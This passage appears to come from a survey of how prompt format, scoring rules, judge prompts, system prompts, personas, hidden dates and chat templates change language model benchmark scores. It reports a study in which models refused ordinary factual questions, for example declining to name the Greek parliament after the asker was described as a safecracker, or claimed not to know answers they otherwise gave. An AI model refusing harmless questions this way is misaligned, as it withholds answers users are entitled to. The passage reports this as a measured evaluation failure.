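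The JSON wrapper asked for a JSON object without Markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with a code fence, the row of backticks that opens a Markdown code block. The extraction rule could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, which may have caused other failures. A code fence uses several tokens, and a model that reasons first, as one wrapper required, may reach the limit before it answers.

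Mehta's results show that the wrapper strongly affects how many replies are unreadable, but they don't show how many of those replies contained a right answer. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. They saved each model's replies and changed only the rule for scoring those that the software could not read, so any difference in the score had to come from the scoring.

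One of the benchmarks, MMAD, tests whether models can tell if an industrial part is defective. MMAD's own scoring rule assigns an unreadable reply to the option with the most similar spelling, so "The object is a nail" counts as "Yes". Llama 3.2 11B scored 74.1% with this rule and 52.2% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Pixtral 12B scored 65.6% and 44.4%, respectively. The other three models answered with readable letters, so their scores were the same under both methods.

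Human annotators then read 110 of the unreadable replies without seeing the correct answers. The model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the similar-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong was also inaccurate, since 17% stated the right answer in words. Scoring can therefore produce large errors in both directions. But most of these replies contained no answer, so they were not correct answers in unexpected words.

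*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports even larger gaps. One model scored 0.3% when its output had to match the reference answer exactly and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with that answer. On another task, the official software calculated accuracy only over the replies it could read. Only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies were readable, and both were correct, so its accuracy was 100% under this method.

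Unreadable replies to simple multiple-choice questions come mostly from weaker models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often regular expressions (text patterns) failed to extract an answer on six such benchmarks. Extraction failed for at most 3.6% of replies from Gemma 3 27B, but for 66% to 99% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7B parameters.

Complicated answer formats still cause scoring problems for the strongest models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tests models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad and compares answers with the key by position, so a missing line can misalign all the answers after it. Better parsing of the same outputs raised the score of a Claude Opus model from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores did not change for runs that had already parsed cleanly.

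### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues' human marking supports their claim about averages but also shows its limits. On GPQA, Gemma 2's replies were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 52% of questions. The human markers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on these replies, so the changes came from differences in the model's answers, not from rigid scoring.

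Gemma 2 may have been guessing on some of these questions, and guesses change easily. But it did not make a new guess every time. If it had picked one of four options at random under each template, all 12 results would have agreed on only about 3% of questions.

Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many answers change, because gains and losses mostly cancel. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions had mixed results across templates, or about 164 of the 1,172 in the test set. If each of these independently had an even chance of being answered correctly under each template, the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of √(164 × 0.25) = 6.4 questions, or 0.55 points of accuracy. This is close to the half point that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 with the judge, so an average that steady is compatible with one question in seven depending on the template.

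These item flips hardly matter when comparing average scores, but they do matter to anyone who relies on single answers. The average also gives little indication of how many items flip. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared prompts for extracting information from medical records with Llama 3 70B and found that prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates when reworded.

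A changed answer is evidence of prompt sensitivity only if the answer would have stayed the same under the old prompt, and with random sampling it often would not. In Mehta's data, 42.3% of questions received more than one answer over five runs with the same wrapper. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested commercial models both by reordering the answer options and by repeating the original order. Reordering changed the answers about as often as repeating did, and the excess was clearly greater than zero for only one model, gpt-6-luna. Without the repeats, an evaluator could have attributed all of these changes to the order.

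### Code that passes or fails its tests

Programming benchmarks avoid the problem of varied wording in answers because they run the model's code against a set of tests. If prompt sensitivity came entirely from scoring methods misreading differently worded answers, it should almost disappear on these benchmarks.

Pure format changes had little effect on scores in two studies. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on HumanEval, which has 164 short problems, and on 1,055 longer competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Typos and formatting noise lowered the average score by 1.5 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. *PromptResponse* (2026) ran each prompt ten times and found average pass rates of 87.3% for YAML, 88.6% for plain text, 89.0% for Markdown and 90.1% for JSON.

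Changes of wording had larger effects. When Akli and colleagues replaced precise terms with vaguer ones and renamed functions and variables, the average score on HumanEval fell by 7.1 points. GPT-5 mini failed 13 problems it had previously solved and solved only one it had previously failed, a difference too lopsided to be chance. (The paper's table of changed results labels this row GPT-4o mini, but the numbers match GPT-5 mini's scores.) Most of GPT-5 mini's loss remained when the function kept its original name, while Claude Sonnet 4's score didn't fall until the function name changed too. No scoring artifact explains GPT-5 mini's loss from the vaguer description, though the vaguer description also makes the task somewhat harder.

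On LiveCodeBench, the same kind of rewording left GPT-5 mini's score at exactly 52.5%, because 62 problems changed from fail to pass and 62 from pass to fail. Akli and colleagues ran each prompt once and assumed that a second run would give the same result. Commercial models can vary between runs even at temperature zero, which corresponds to greedy decoding, so some of these 124 problems might have flipped without any rewording. The longer problem statements repeat much of their information in examples and input rules, which may be why vague wording lowered the average so little.

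*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) reports larger spreads from combining three answer formats with three personas and three levels of urgency. Across the 27 combinations, the best and worst scores differed by 14.6 points for GPT-4o mini and 12.8 for GPT-4o, but by only 6.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. The test has 164 problems, so six points is about ten problems, and noise alone could produce a good part of a gap that size between the best and worst of 27 scores. Noise is a less likely explanation for the larger gaps in the two GPT-4o models.

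Even when a test runs the model's code, software first has to find that code in the reply. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems when the prompt added no format, persona or urgency, and between 77% and 92% under the other combinations. It averaged about 88% when the prompt required JSON or XML, about 11 points higher than when no format was required. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden reasoning makes it benefit from a fixed output template. But replies without a required format went through a different extraction procedure, which may have missed some working code.

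### The judge has a prompt too

Hua and colleagues used another language model to mark the answers, and that model also receives a prompt. They used one judging prompt, with small adjustments for each benchmark, and did not test other wordings.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 language model judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. They also repeated the instructions unchanged to see how often a judge disagreed with itself. They measured the drop in agreement due to rewording by subtracting the agreement between wordings from the agreement between repeats. The drop averaged 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

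The width of the rating scale explains much of the result for coherence, since the drop shrank to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high and low. They also treated each company's judges as a cluster, because models from one company may share weaknesses. In that analysis, only coherence and factual accuracy had drops clearly above two points, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect.

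Judges of open-ended answers can also change their verdicts when nothing is reworded. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed responses to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Rerunning the same setup at temperature zero changed 21.2% of the verdicts, though the overall score moved by only about one point. Instructing the judge to put accuracy first moved the overall score by half a point. With those instructions, 26.9% of verdicts differed from the original setup, 6.7 points more than reruns alone would explain.

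Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that replacing the judging prompt with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. The study used two OpenAI models as judges and chose pairs of responses that were close in quality. With 20 votes per prompt, some of these majorities could have changed by chance.

These results do not transfer directly to Hua and colleagues' judge, which had an easier task. It was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the reply matched, whereas the judges in the other three studies had no answer key. It agreed almost perfectly with the human markers on the multiple-choice benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, where the answers are free phrases, agreement was lower, at 0.67 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the human markers agreed with each other only about as much.

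The judging prompt still affects the verdicts when the judge has an answer key. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested several judging prompts that included a reference answer. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 88% to 94% of cases correctly when asked for an overall verdict, depending on the wording, and 78% when asked to check the response claim by claim.

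Random judging errors would make scores vary more across templates, so an unreliable judge is unlikely to have produced Hua and colleagues' steady averages. A judge that accepted nearly every answer could hide real differences, but the human marking rules that out for the models and benchmarks it covered. Their conclusion about averages therefore holds despite the criticism of judges. Their general recommendation to use judges has less support, especially for tasks without an answer key.

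### Whether following the format is part of the ability

Whether a code fence around correct JSON counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the score, as with the missing colon in the reply about the Earth's core. If the model's output goes to a program that cannot handle the fence, Phi-4's accuracy of 0.7% fairly describes how the model would perform. A developer could remove the fence with a line of code, or prevent it with constrained decoding, which allows the model to generate only tokens that fit the required structure. The low score therefore describes the model and the software together, and better software could raise it without changing the model.

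*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, argues that formatting should be tested separately, with tests such as IFEval, and that minor formatting differences should not affect other benchmarks. In its evaluation on MMLU, Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen3 32B when regular expressions extracted the answers but lost according to both the judge and human markers, so the regular-expression scores would have misled someone choosing between the two models for their knowledge.

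A reply that contains no answer is harder to blame on the scoring. In Hasan and Lwowski's study, Pixtral once responded to a request for a letter with "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." That reply is useless to a user, and no scoring rule should give it credit. But it does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge, because the model might have answered under a different prompt. Such a reply is even weaker evidence of missing knowledge when it comes from a base model, which was never trained to follow formatting requests.

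### What each side has established

Hua and colleagues showed that an instruction-tuned model's average accuracy on short questions depends much less on the template when the scoring is based on what the model writes. If scores based on option probabilities vary by tens of points across templates, that is therefore poor evidence that the model's written answers changed as much. When scores come from generated text, Mehta's results suggest checking first for unreadable replies. Neither study covers base models, which evaluators often have to score by probabilities.

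Prompts also change the answers themselves. Human marking on GPQA shows this for single questions, and GPT-5 mini's losses on HumanEval show it for an average score, although the HumanEval prompts differed in wording and not just format. It is less certain how many flips the prompt causes, because few of these studies repeated the original prompt for comparison. For models released in 2026, the linguistics results suggest that scoring is still a source of error, and the option-order results point to ordinary variation between runs. Neither experiment changed the separators, labels or instructions, so it is still unclear how sensitive the newest models are to those.

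## System prompts, personas and hidden metadata

Changing a separator or a label gives the model no new information, but changing the standing instructions in the system prompt can. "You are a helpful assistant." adds nothing to a question about the Earth's core, whereas a list of rules for the answer gives the model more to work with. In an evaluation, the slot for the system prompt can be in one of four states:

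- It can be empty. As Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, point out, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 recommend this.
- It can hold the developer's default text. Qwen2.5 models have one in their chat template.
- It can hold text that the evaluator wrote, such as a role for the model or a description of the task.
- It can hold text that the provider or the template inserts without showing it to the evaluator, most often the current date.

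An evaluator can easily be wrong about whether a prompt includes the current date. The templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, put the date above the evaluator's system prompt. Qwen3's template does not add the date, but in *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 still reported it when they called the model through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. Something between the evaluator and the model must have added the date to the prompt.

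### Giving the model a persona

A prompt can assign the model a persona, as in "You are a lawyer", or describe the person asking, as in "You are talking to a lawyer". Prompting guides often recommend a persona that fits the question, on the theory that a model in the role of a lawyer will answer legal questions better.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested personas on 2,410 factual questions from 26 MMLU subjects. They used 162 roles, made up of 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as mother or friend. They assigned each role to the model in some prompts and to the asker in others, and used a control prompt that contained only the question. The nine instruction-tuned models came from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and date from 2022 to 2024, so the results describe older models.

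Across the models, no role gave significantly higher accuracy than the control. For a given model, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, and some lowered it. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller Llama, while none of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B or 72B.

Models scored only 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the subject of the question than with roles that did not, a difference of about ten questions in 2,410. This compares roles with each other, so it does not show that a matching role is better than no role. Scores were also slightly higher when the prompt described the asker than when it gave the model a persona.

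Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy when the best role was chosen separately for each question. Accuracy rose substantially, but choosing this way required knowing which roles had produced the right answer. With 162 roles to choose from, at least one will often answer a multiple-choice question correctly even if the roles change the answer at random.

Picking a good role in advance is a better test, and Zheng and colleagues tried several methods. One chose the role whose wording was most similar to the question, and another trained a classifier to predict which roles would succeed. A third used a classifier to identify the question's subject, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and then chose the role that had done best on that subject in the training questions. Most methods barely beat a random choice of role, and for Qwen2.5 72B they did worse. The results fit the view that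 a persona mostly changes uncertain answers without reliably improving them. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, so a persona could still matter for open-ended writing, where the requested voice is part of the task.

### Describing the person who asks

People often mention their job or their worries when they ask a chatbot a question. The correct answer to a factual question does not depend on these details, so a robust model's accuracy should stay the same when they are included.

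Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a short description of the asker before questions from five benchmarks. Some descriptions matched the question, such as a trainee chronobiologist asking about a pioneer of that field. Others came at random from a large collection, so that an aspiring shipbroker might ask the same thing. The effects were largest on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe:

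| Model | No description (%) | Matching asker (%) | Random asker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

All six losses with a random asker are statistically significant. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, but no other model lost more than about a point. None of the changes on GPQA was significant.

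Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a random description changed whether the reply was correct. In 868 cases, the model replied that it did not know something, often after answering the same question correctly without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. One model, told that the asker was a skilled safecracker, declined to say which country's parliament is called the Vouli and warned about illegal activities instead. In 35 cases, the model answered as if the description applied to itself. For example, one model, told that the asker was an orthodontist, replied that its own knowledge was limited to dentistry. A more lenient scoring rule would still mark these replies wrong because they contain no answer.

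The gains with matching askers are harder to interpret because the tested models wrote the askers' descriptions with access to the question, and a description can reveal part of the answer. For a question about where the chronobiologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, one description mentioned German universities.

Some descriptions of the asker affected even the strongest Claude model in the study. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.5% with no description, 16.0% when the asker was described as a sceptic and 14.5% when the asker was described as credulous. Refusals may account for some of the drop.

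Akpinar and colleagues measured all these figures with a system prompt that asked for objective, accurate and concise answers. They added it after a trial with the Claude models, in which it usually reduced the effect of the descriptions. Describing a random asker changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its original value without the system prompt, and by 0.3% with it. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the change shrank only from 89% to 58%. A system prompt can therefore alter a score indirectly, by changing how the model treats other text in the prompt.

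### System prompts in tests of instruction following

The system prompt seems likely to matter on instruction-following benchmarks because they measure whether a model obeys explicit rules. Two of them include a direct comparison.

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ from IFEval, a set of 541 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. They added nine variants of each request. Each variant rewords the request, adds a compatible rule, or changes the task or a detail such as the number of words. A model passes a group of ten requests, the original and its variants, only if all ten replies satisfy the rules being checked. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original requests but 78.4% of the groups.

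They then compared six system prompt settings: the one the developer recommends, three personas, the role of a Python programmer, and a request to follow instructions well. The developer's setting, which is empty for some models, tended to give the best results. Certain personas reduced the pass rate by up to 8.2%, and the request to follow instructions did not help. One persona clearly lowered Qwen3 8B's score but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B's, so using that persona for every model would have changed the comparison between them.

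The strict pass rule magnifies small effects. If the ten replies were independent and each had a 95% chance of success, a model would pass 60% of the sets. At 94% per reply, it would pass 54%. Replies to related requests are not independent, so the rule magnifies effects less than this example suggests. Even so, a loss of several points on IFEval++ can come from a much smaller loss on each request.

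*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, which tests models in long conversations where the user keeps adding, changing and removing rules. A conversation ends after three failures in a row. The benchmark normally uses a system prompt that explains the task's requirements, but Jia and colleagues tested three models without it on 50 of the 150 conversations. In the table, robustness is the share of turns in which the model obeyed every rule, averaged over conversations.

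| Model | Robustness with system prompt (%) | Robustness without (%) | Average turns with | Average turns without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.7 | 37.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that a system prompt helps more capable models most. Three models are too few to establish that, and the two smaller differences could be noise, given that GPT-5's robustness was 71.2% on a subset of 30 conversations and 66.4% on all 150. Gemini's nine-point drop without the system prompt is harder to dismiss as noise, but it does not show sensitivity to trivial wording, because the prompt contained information about the task.

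The choice of system prompt made no systematic difference in a third benchmark, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants that store facts about a user and insert them into the system prompt of later conversations. It measures how often models bring up stored facts where they don't belong, defer to the user's stored beliefs, or fail to use a relevant fact. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues compared three system prompts, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using five models from 2025 and samples of 50.

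GPT-5.2 deferred to stored beliefs in 58% of cases under all three prompts. Some other rates varied more, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misusing unrelated facts, which was 38% under two of the prompts and 50% under the third. But with 50 cases, the standard error of each rate is about seven points, and the shifts had no common direction across models. Samples this small could have missed moderate effects. Several models also deferred to the user in every case, so no prompt could have raised their rates.

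Specific rules for using the stored facts did change the results. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore stored facts unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also made them miss more relevant facts. More detailed rules balanced the two better, mainly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them. This fits the results from the other two benchmarks, since the memory rules and EvolIF's description of the task gave the models a new rule to apply, while general assistant wording and a plea to follow instructions did not.

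### A date the evaluator does not see

The current date does not help a model solve a school mathematics problem. It also changes every day, so if it affects the answers, two evaluators running the same test a week apart can get different scores without changing anything.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this effect with nine open models of 4B to 120B parameters from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS families. For multiple-choice questions, the system prompt contained only the words "Current date:" and a date. They tested every date in 2024 and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. The six datasets were MMLU, GPQA, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HumanEval and a test of translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. They used GPT-OSS 120B to check the questions and found none whose answer depended on the date.

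The table shows the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst dates, first averaged over the nine models and then for the most affected model. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 points | 3.51 points |
| GPQA | 3.80 points | 6.06 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.46 points | 2.53 points |
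| GSM8K | 7.75 points | 14.42 points |
| HumanEval | 4.81 points | 7.32 points |
| Translation | 1.53 to 1.88 BLEU, depending on the language | 2.84 BLEU |

The effect averaged 2.5 points across the three multiple-choice benchmarks. With five demonstrations in the prompt, it averaged 2.3 points, so the demonstrations hardly reduced it.

These gaps are between the best and worst dates in a whole year. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. Scores from two ordinary days would usually differ by less than one point.

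The paper lists 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, but the gaps suggest much smaller samples. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, and some of them could not arise from 1,319 questions. Of the 18 MMLU gaps, with and without demonstrations, 16 are multiples of 1/285, which would correspond to five questions from each of the 57 subjects. If the samples were 285 and 132 questions, the average gap is about seven questions on MMLU and ten on GSM8K. Date effects that partly cancel over thousands of questions would look larger in samples this small.

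On GSM8K, HumanEval and translation, random sampling may also have contributed to the variation. The models generated answers by sampling at their default settings, with a fixed random seed so that repeated runs with the same date gave identical text. A new date slightly changes the next-token probabilities, so the same random numbers can select a different token, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. Changing the seed while keeping the date would also produce different answers, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report that comparison. Some or even most of the 7.75 points on GSM8K may therefore be ordinary sampling variation. The multiple-choice results do not have this problem because they come from option probabilities.

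Scoring by option letters may exaggerate the effect for some models in another way. GPT-OSS 120B had the largest gap on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. Without a date, it scored 32.3% on GPQA, below the 20B version's 43.9%, which suggests that this scoring method worked poorly for the larger model.

No date gave consistently higher scores. Accuracy showed no common trend over the year, with a median correlation of 0.02 between date and score. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models on one benchmark, or one model on two benchmarks, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This held even for models from the same family. Scores without a date fell within the range of scores with dates. Removing the date therefore stops the daily variation but does not systematically raise scores.

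The answers that changed were mostly ones the model had been unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen option an average probability of 84% on questions where its answer stayed the same all year, and 42% where it changed. Confidence was not a reliable guide to which answers would change for Gemma 3 4B, which still gave those answers an average probability of 89%.

The ranking of nearly tied models can flip for the same reason. In the paper's example, GPT-OSS 120B overtook Qwen3-Next 80B at the top of the MMLU ranking when the date changed from June 26 to June 27, 2024. Without a date, the two models were 0.7 points apart.

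Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than technical factors such as the type of processor. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy as a percentage of the mean was 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes (the number of questions processed together) and 0.48% across three types of graphics processor. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because the differences amount to a fraction of a point of accuracy on one model and an estimate from three processors is uncertain. Six different wordings of the system prompt also gave 0.78%, which makes it more likely that the model was reacting to a changed system prompt in general than to the particular dates.

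Outsiders cannot set a commercial model's hidden date, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days, December 3 to 9, 2025, with an empty system prompt, temperature zero and reasoning off. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to four points, or about eight of its 198 questions, while two runs on the same day always gave the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the variation to the date. This is plausible, but OpenAI could also have changed its software or hardware between days, and same-day repeats cannot distinguish between these explanations.

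### What changes inside the model

A score shows only whether an answer changed. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) examined models' activations, the internal values that each layer computes for every token. The study ran 100 queries through 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5B to 72B parameters, once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 system prompts. The system prompts fell into five groups: minimal instructions, personas, safety rules, output formats and restrictions to a subject.

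For each layer, let X contain the activations without the system prompt and Y those with it, with one row per token and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Usama and Chang's similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both conditions, and it approaches 0 as the patterns diverge. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA over the queries fell below 0.95. The share of changed layers is what they call penetration.

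Averaged over the 20 prompts, penetration ranged from 3.6% of layers in Qwen2.5 1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo 2 7B. In the 14 models with up to 14B parameters, personas changed an average of 50% of layers, output formats 45%, subject restrictions 26%, safety rules 7% and minimal instructions 5%. Prompt length does not explain the order, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the personas.

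Usama and Chang then measured how much each model's text changed with the system prompt. They compared the texts generated under different prompts using ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, and took one minus the average score as the size of the behavioural effect. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between penetration and this effect was 0.761, so models whose layers changed more also tended to produce text that varied more across system prompts.

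The correlation does not directly measure accuracy. Two correct explanations in different words can share little text and count as a large change, while a change from "The answer is B" to "The answer is C" counts as small even when it flips the score. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 17 models, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.9. That interval assumes the models are independent, but six are Qwen2.5 models, all with penetration of about 20% or less. Some other difference between model families could explain both quantities.

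To test causation, Usama and Chang replaced the activations in the five most affected layers with those from the run without a system prompt, and did the same for the five least affected layers. In 16 of 17 models, replacing activations in the most affected layers changed the output more. This supports the idea that the changed layers contribute to the change in text, but the test used only ten programming queries per model and measured the share of output lines that looked like code, not whether the code worked.

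Some of the activation results match the earlier persona study. Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, whose accuracy did not respond significantly to any of the 162 roles, had low penetration, at 18% and 20%. Llama 3.1 70B, whose predecessor had more roles that lowered accuracy, had 64%. But personas also changed more layers overall than the other prompts did, even though most personas had little effect on accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

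## Chat templates, role markers and special tokens

A chat template joins the system prompt, the demonstrations and the question into one string before an instruction-tuned model receives them. If the template is missing, faulty or meant for another kind of model, even a carefully written prompt can produce a misleading score. In one 2025 experiment, changing the template lowered a model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% to 0.0%.

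### From messages to tokens

A chat template is a short program that developers usually distribute with the tokenizer. For a system prompt and one question, a typical template works like this:

1. The evaluation software passes the template two messages, with the roles "system" and "user".
2. The template looks for a system message. If there is none, some templates insert a default one.
3. For each message, the template writes a marker that opens a turn, the name of the role, a line break, the text, and a marker that closes the turn.
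4. If the software requests it, the template also opens the assistant's turn and leaves it unfinished.
5. The tokenizer finds the markers in the string and replaces each with its own vocabulary entry. It splits everything else into ordinary tokens. Some tokenizers also put a start-of-text token at the front.

The model then generates the rest of the assistant's turn, and the software stops when the model produces the closing marker.

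A special token has a written form, often a name between angle brackets and vertical bars, but the model receives only the token's number in the vocabulary. If the tokenizer treats the written form as ordinary text, it splits it into several tokens, such as a bracket, a bar and fragments of the name. The prompt looks the same on a screen but no longer contains the special token. Conversely, if a question happens to include the written form of a closing marker and the tokenizer converts it to the special token, the user's turn ends in the middle of the question. Printing the string reveals neither mistake, so an evaluator has to check the token numbers.

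A plain "User:" is ordinary text too. Base models are trained on interviews, scripts and chat logs with similar labels, so "User:" and "Assistant:" can suggest a dialogue. But these labels don't reliably mark where a reply ends, and a base model that has answered the question may write another "User:" line and a new question. A trained role marker has a single function and appears in the same place in every training conversation. During instruction tuning, the model learns to answer after the assistant marker and to finish with the closing one. The base version of the same model may have had little or no training on the markers, even though its tokenizer accepts them.

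### How template faults affect a score

| Fault | What the model receives | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| No template on an instruction-tuned model | Text without turn markers | Replies that continue the question or do not stop, though accuracy sometimes rises |
| A chat template on a base model | Markers or labels it may not have learned to use | Irrelevant or unfinished text and low accuracy, which makes later training look more effective |
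| Missing start token | An ordinary word in the first position | Slightly worse predictions in some models, with normal-looking replies |
| Doubled start token | Two copies, often because the template and the tokenizer each add one | A small change that is easy to mistake for noise |
| Default system prompt | Instructions that the evaluator did not write | Normal-looking replies, but a score that others cannot reproduce with an empty system prompt |
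| Missing assistant marker | A finished user turn with nothing after it | The model may write the marker itself or continue as the user, and option probabilities become unreliable because a letter is no longer the natural next token |

Reading a few replies often reveals a missing assistant marker or a base model that is not answering, but seldom a doubled start token or a default system prompt.

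### A base model that did best without a template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, studied base models that researchers were using to reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. In this training, the model generates answers, a program checks them, and rewarded answers become more likely. The base model has to produce some correct answers from the start, so the prompt matters before training begins.

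The comparison covered three ways of presenting a question. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a conversation in plain words, asks for the reasoning and the answer between tags, and labels the speakers "User:" and "Assistant:". The Qwen template uses Qwen's special tokens and a system prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. The third option was the question alone.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two base models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. It also includes a conventional prompt with four demonstrations. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

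| Model and prompt | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, four demonstrations | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1.5B, R1 template | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.5B, Qwen template | 20.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B, no template | 16.7 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| 7B, four demonstrations | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 |
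| 7B, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7B, Qwen template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 7B, no template | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

(The paper prints 0.2 for the 7B model on AIME without a template, but its average of 38.2 requires 20.0.)

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's scores of 16.7% and 20.0% differ by one problem. But on MATH-500, the same model solved 144 more problems without a template than with Qwen's template.

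The 7B model solved 69% of MATH-500 without a template, so its zeros with the R1 template are more likely due to answers that the grader could not read than to bad reasoning on every problem. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

Other base models responded differently to the templates. Liu and colleagues also gave several models 500 questions from MATH's training set and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply answered the question or just continued the text. Without a template, Qwen2.5 models always answered, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with no template. Leaving out the template is therefore not a good rule for base models in general.

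### Joined training text or leaked test questions

Liu and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included question and answer pairs of the kind used to train chat models. They propose that Qwen's developers joined each question q and answer o into one text and trained the model to predict all of it. The training would then maximise

log P(q, o) = log P(q) + log P(o | q)

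The last term is the log-probability of the answer given the bare question. If the hypothesis is right, a bare question matches the training format, and adding a template moves the prompt away from it. The model would also have already received something close to instruction tuning, so calling it a base model would be misleading. The hypothesis fits the scores, but Liu and colleagues could not check it because they did not have the training text.

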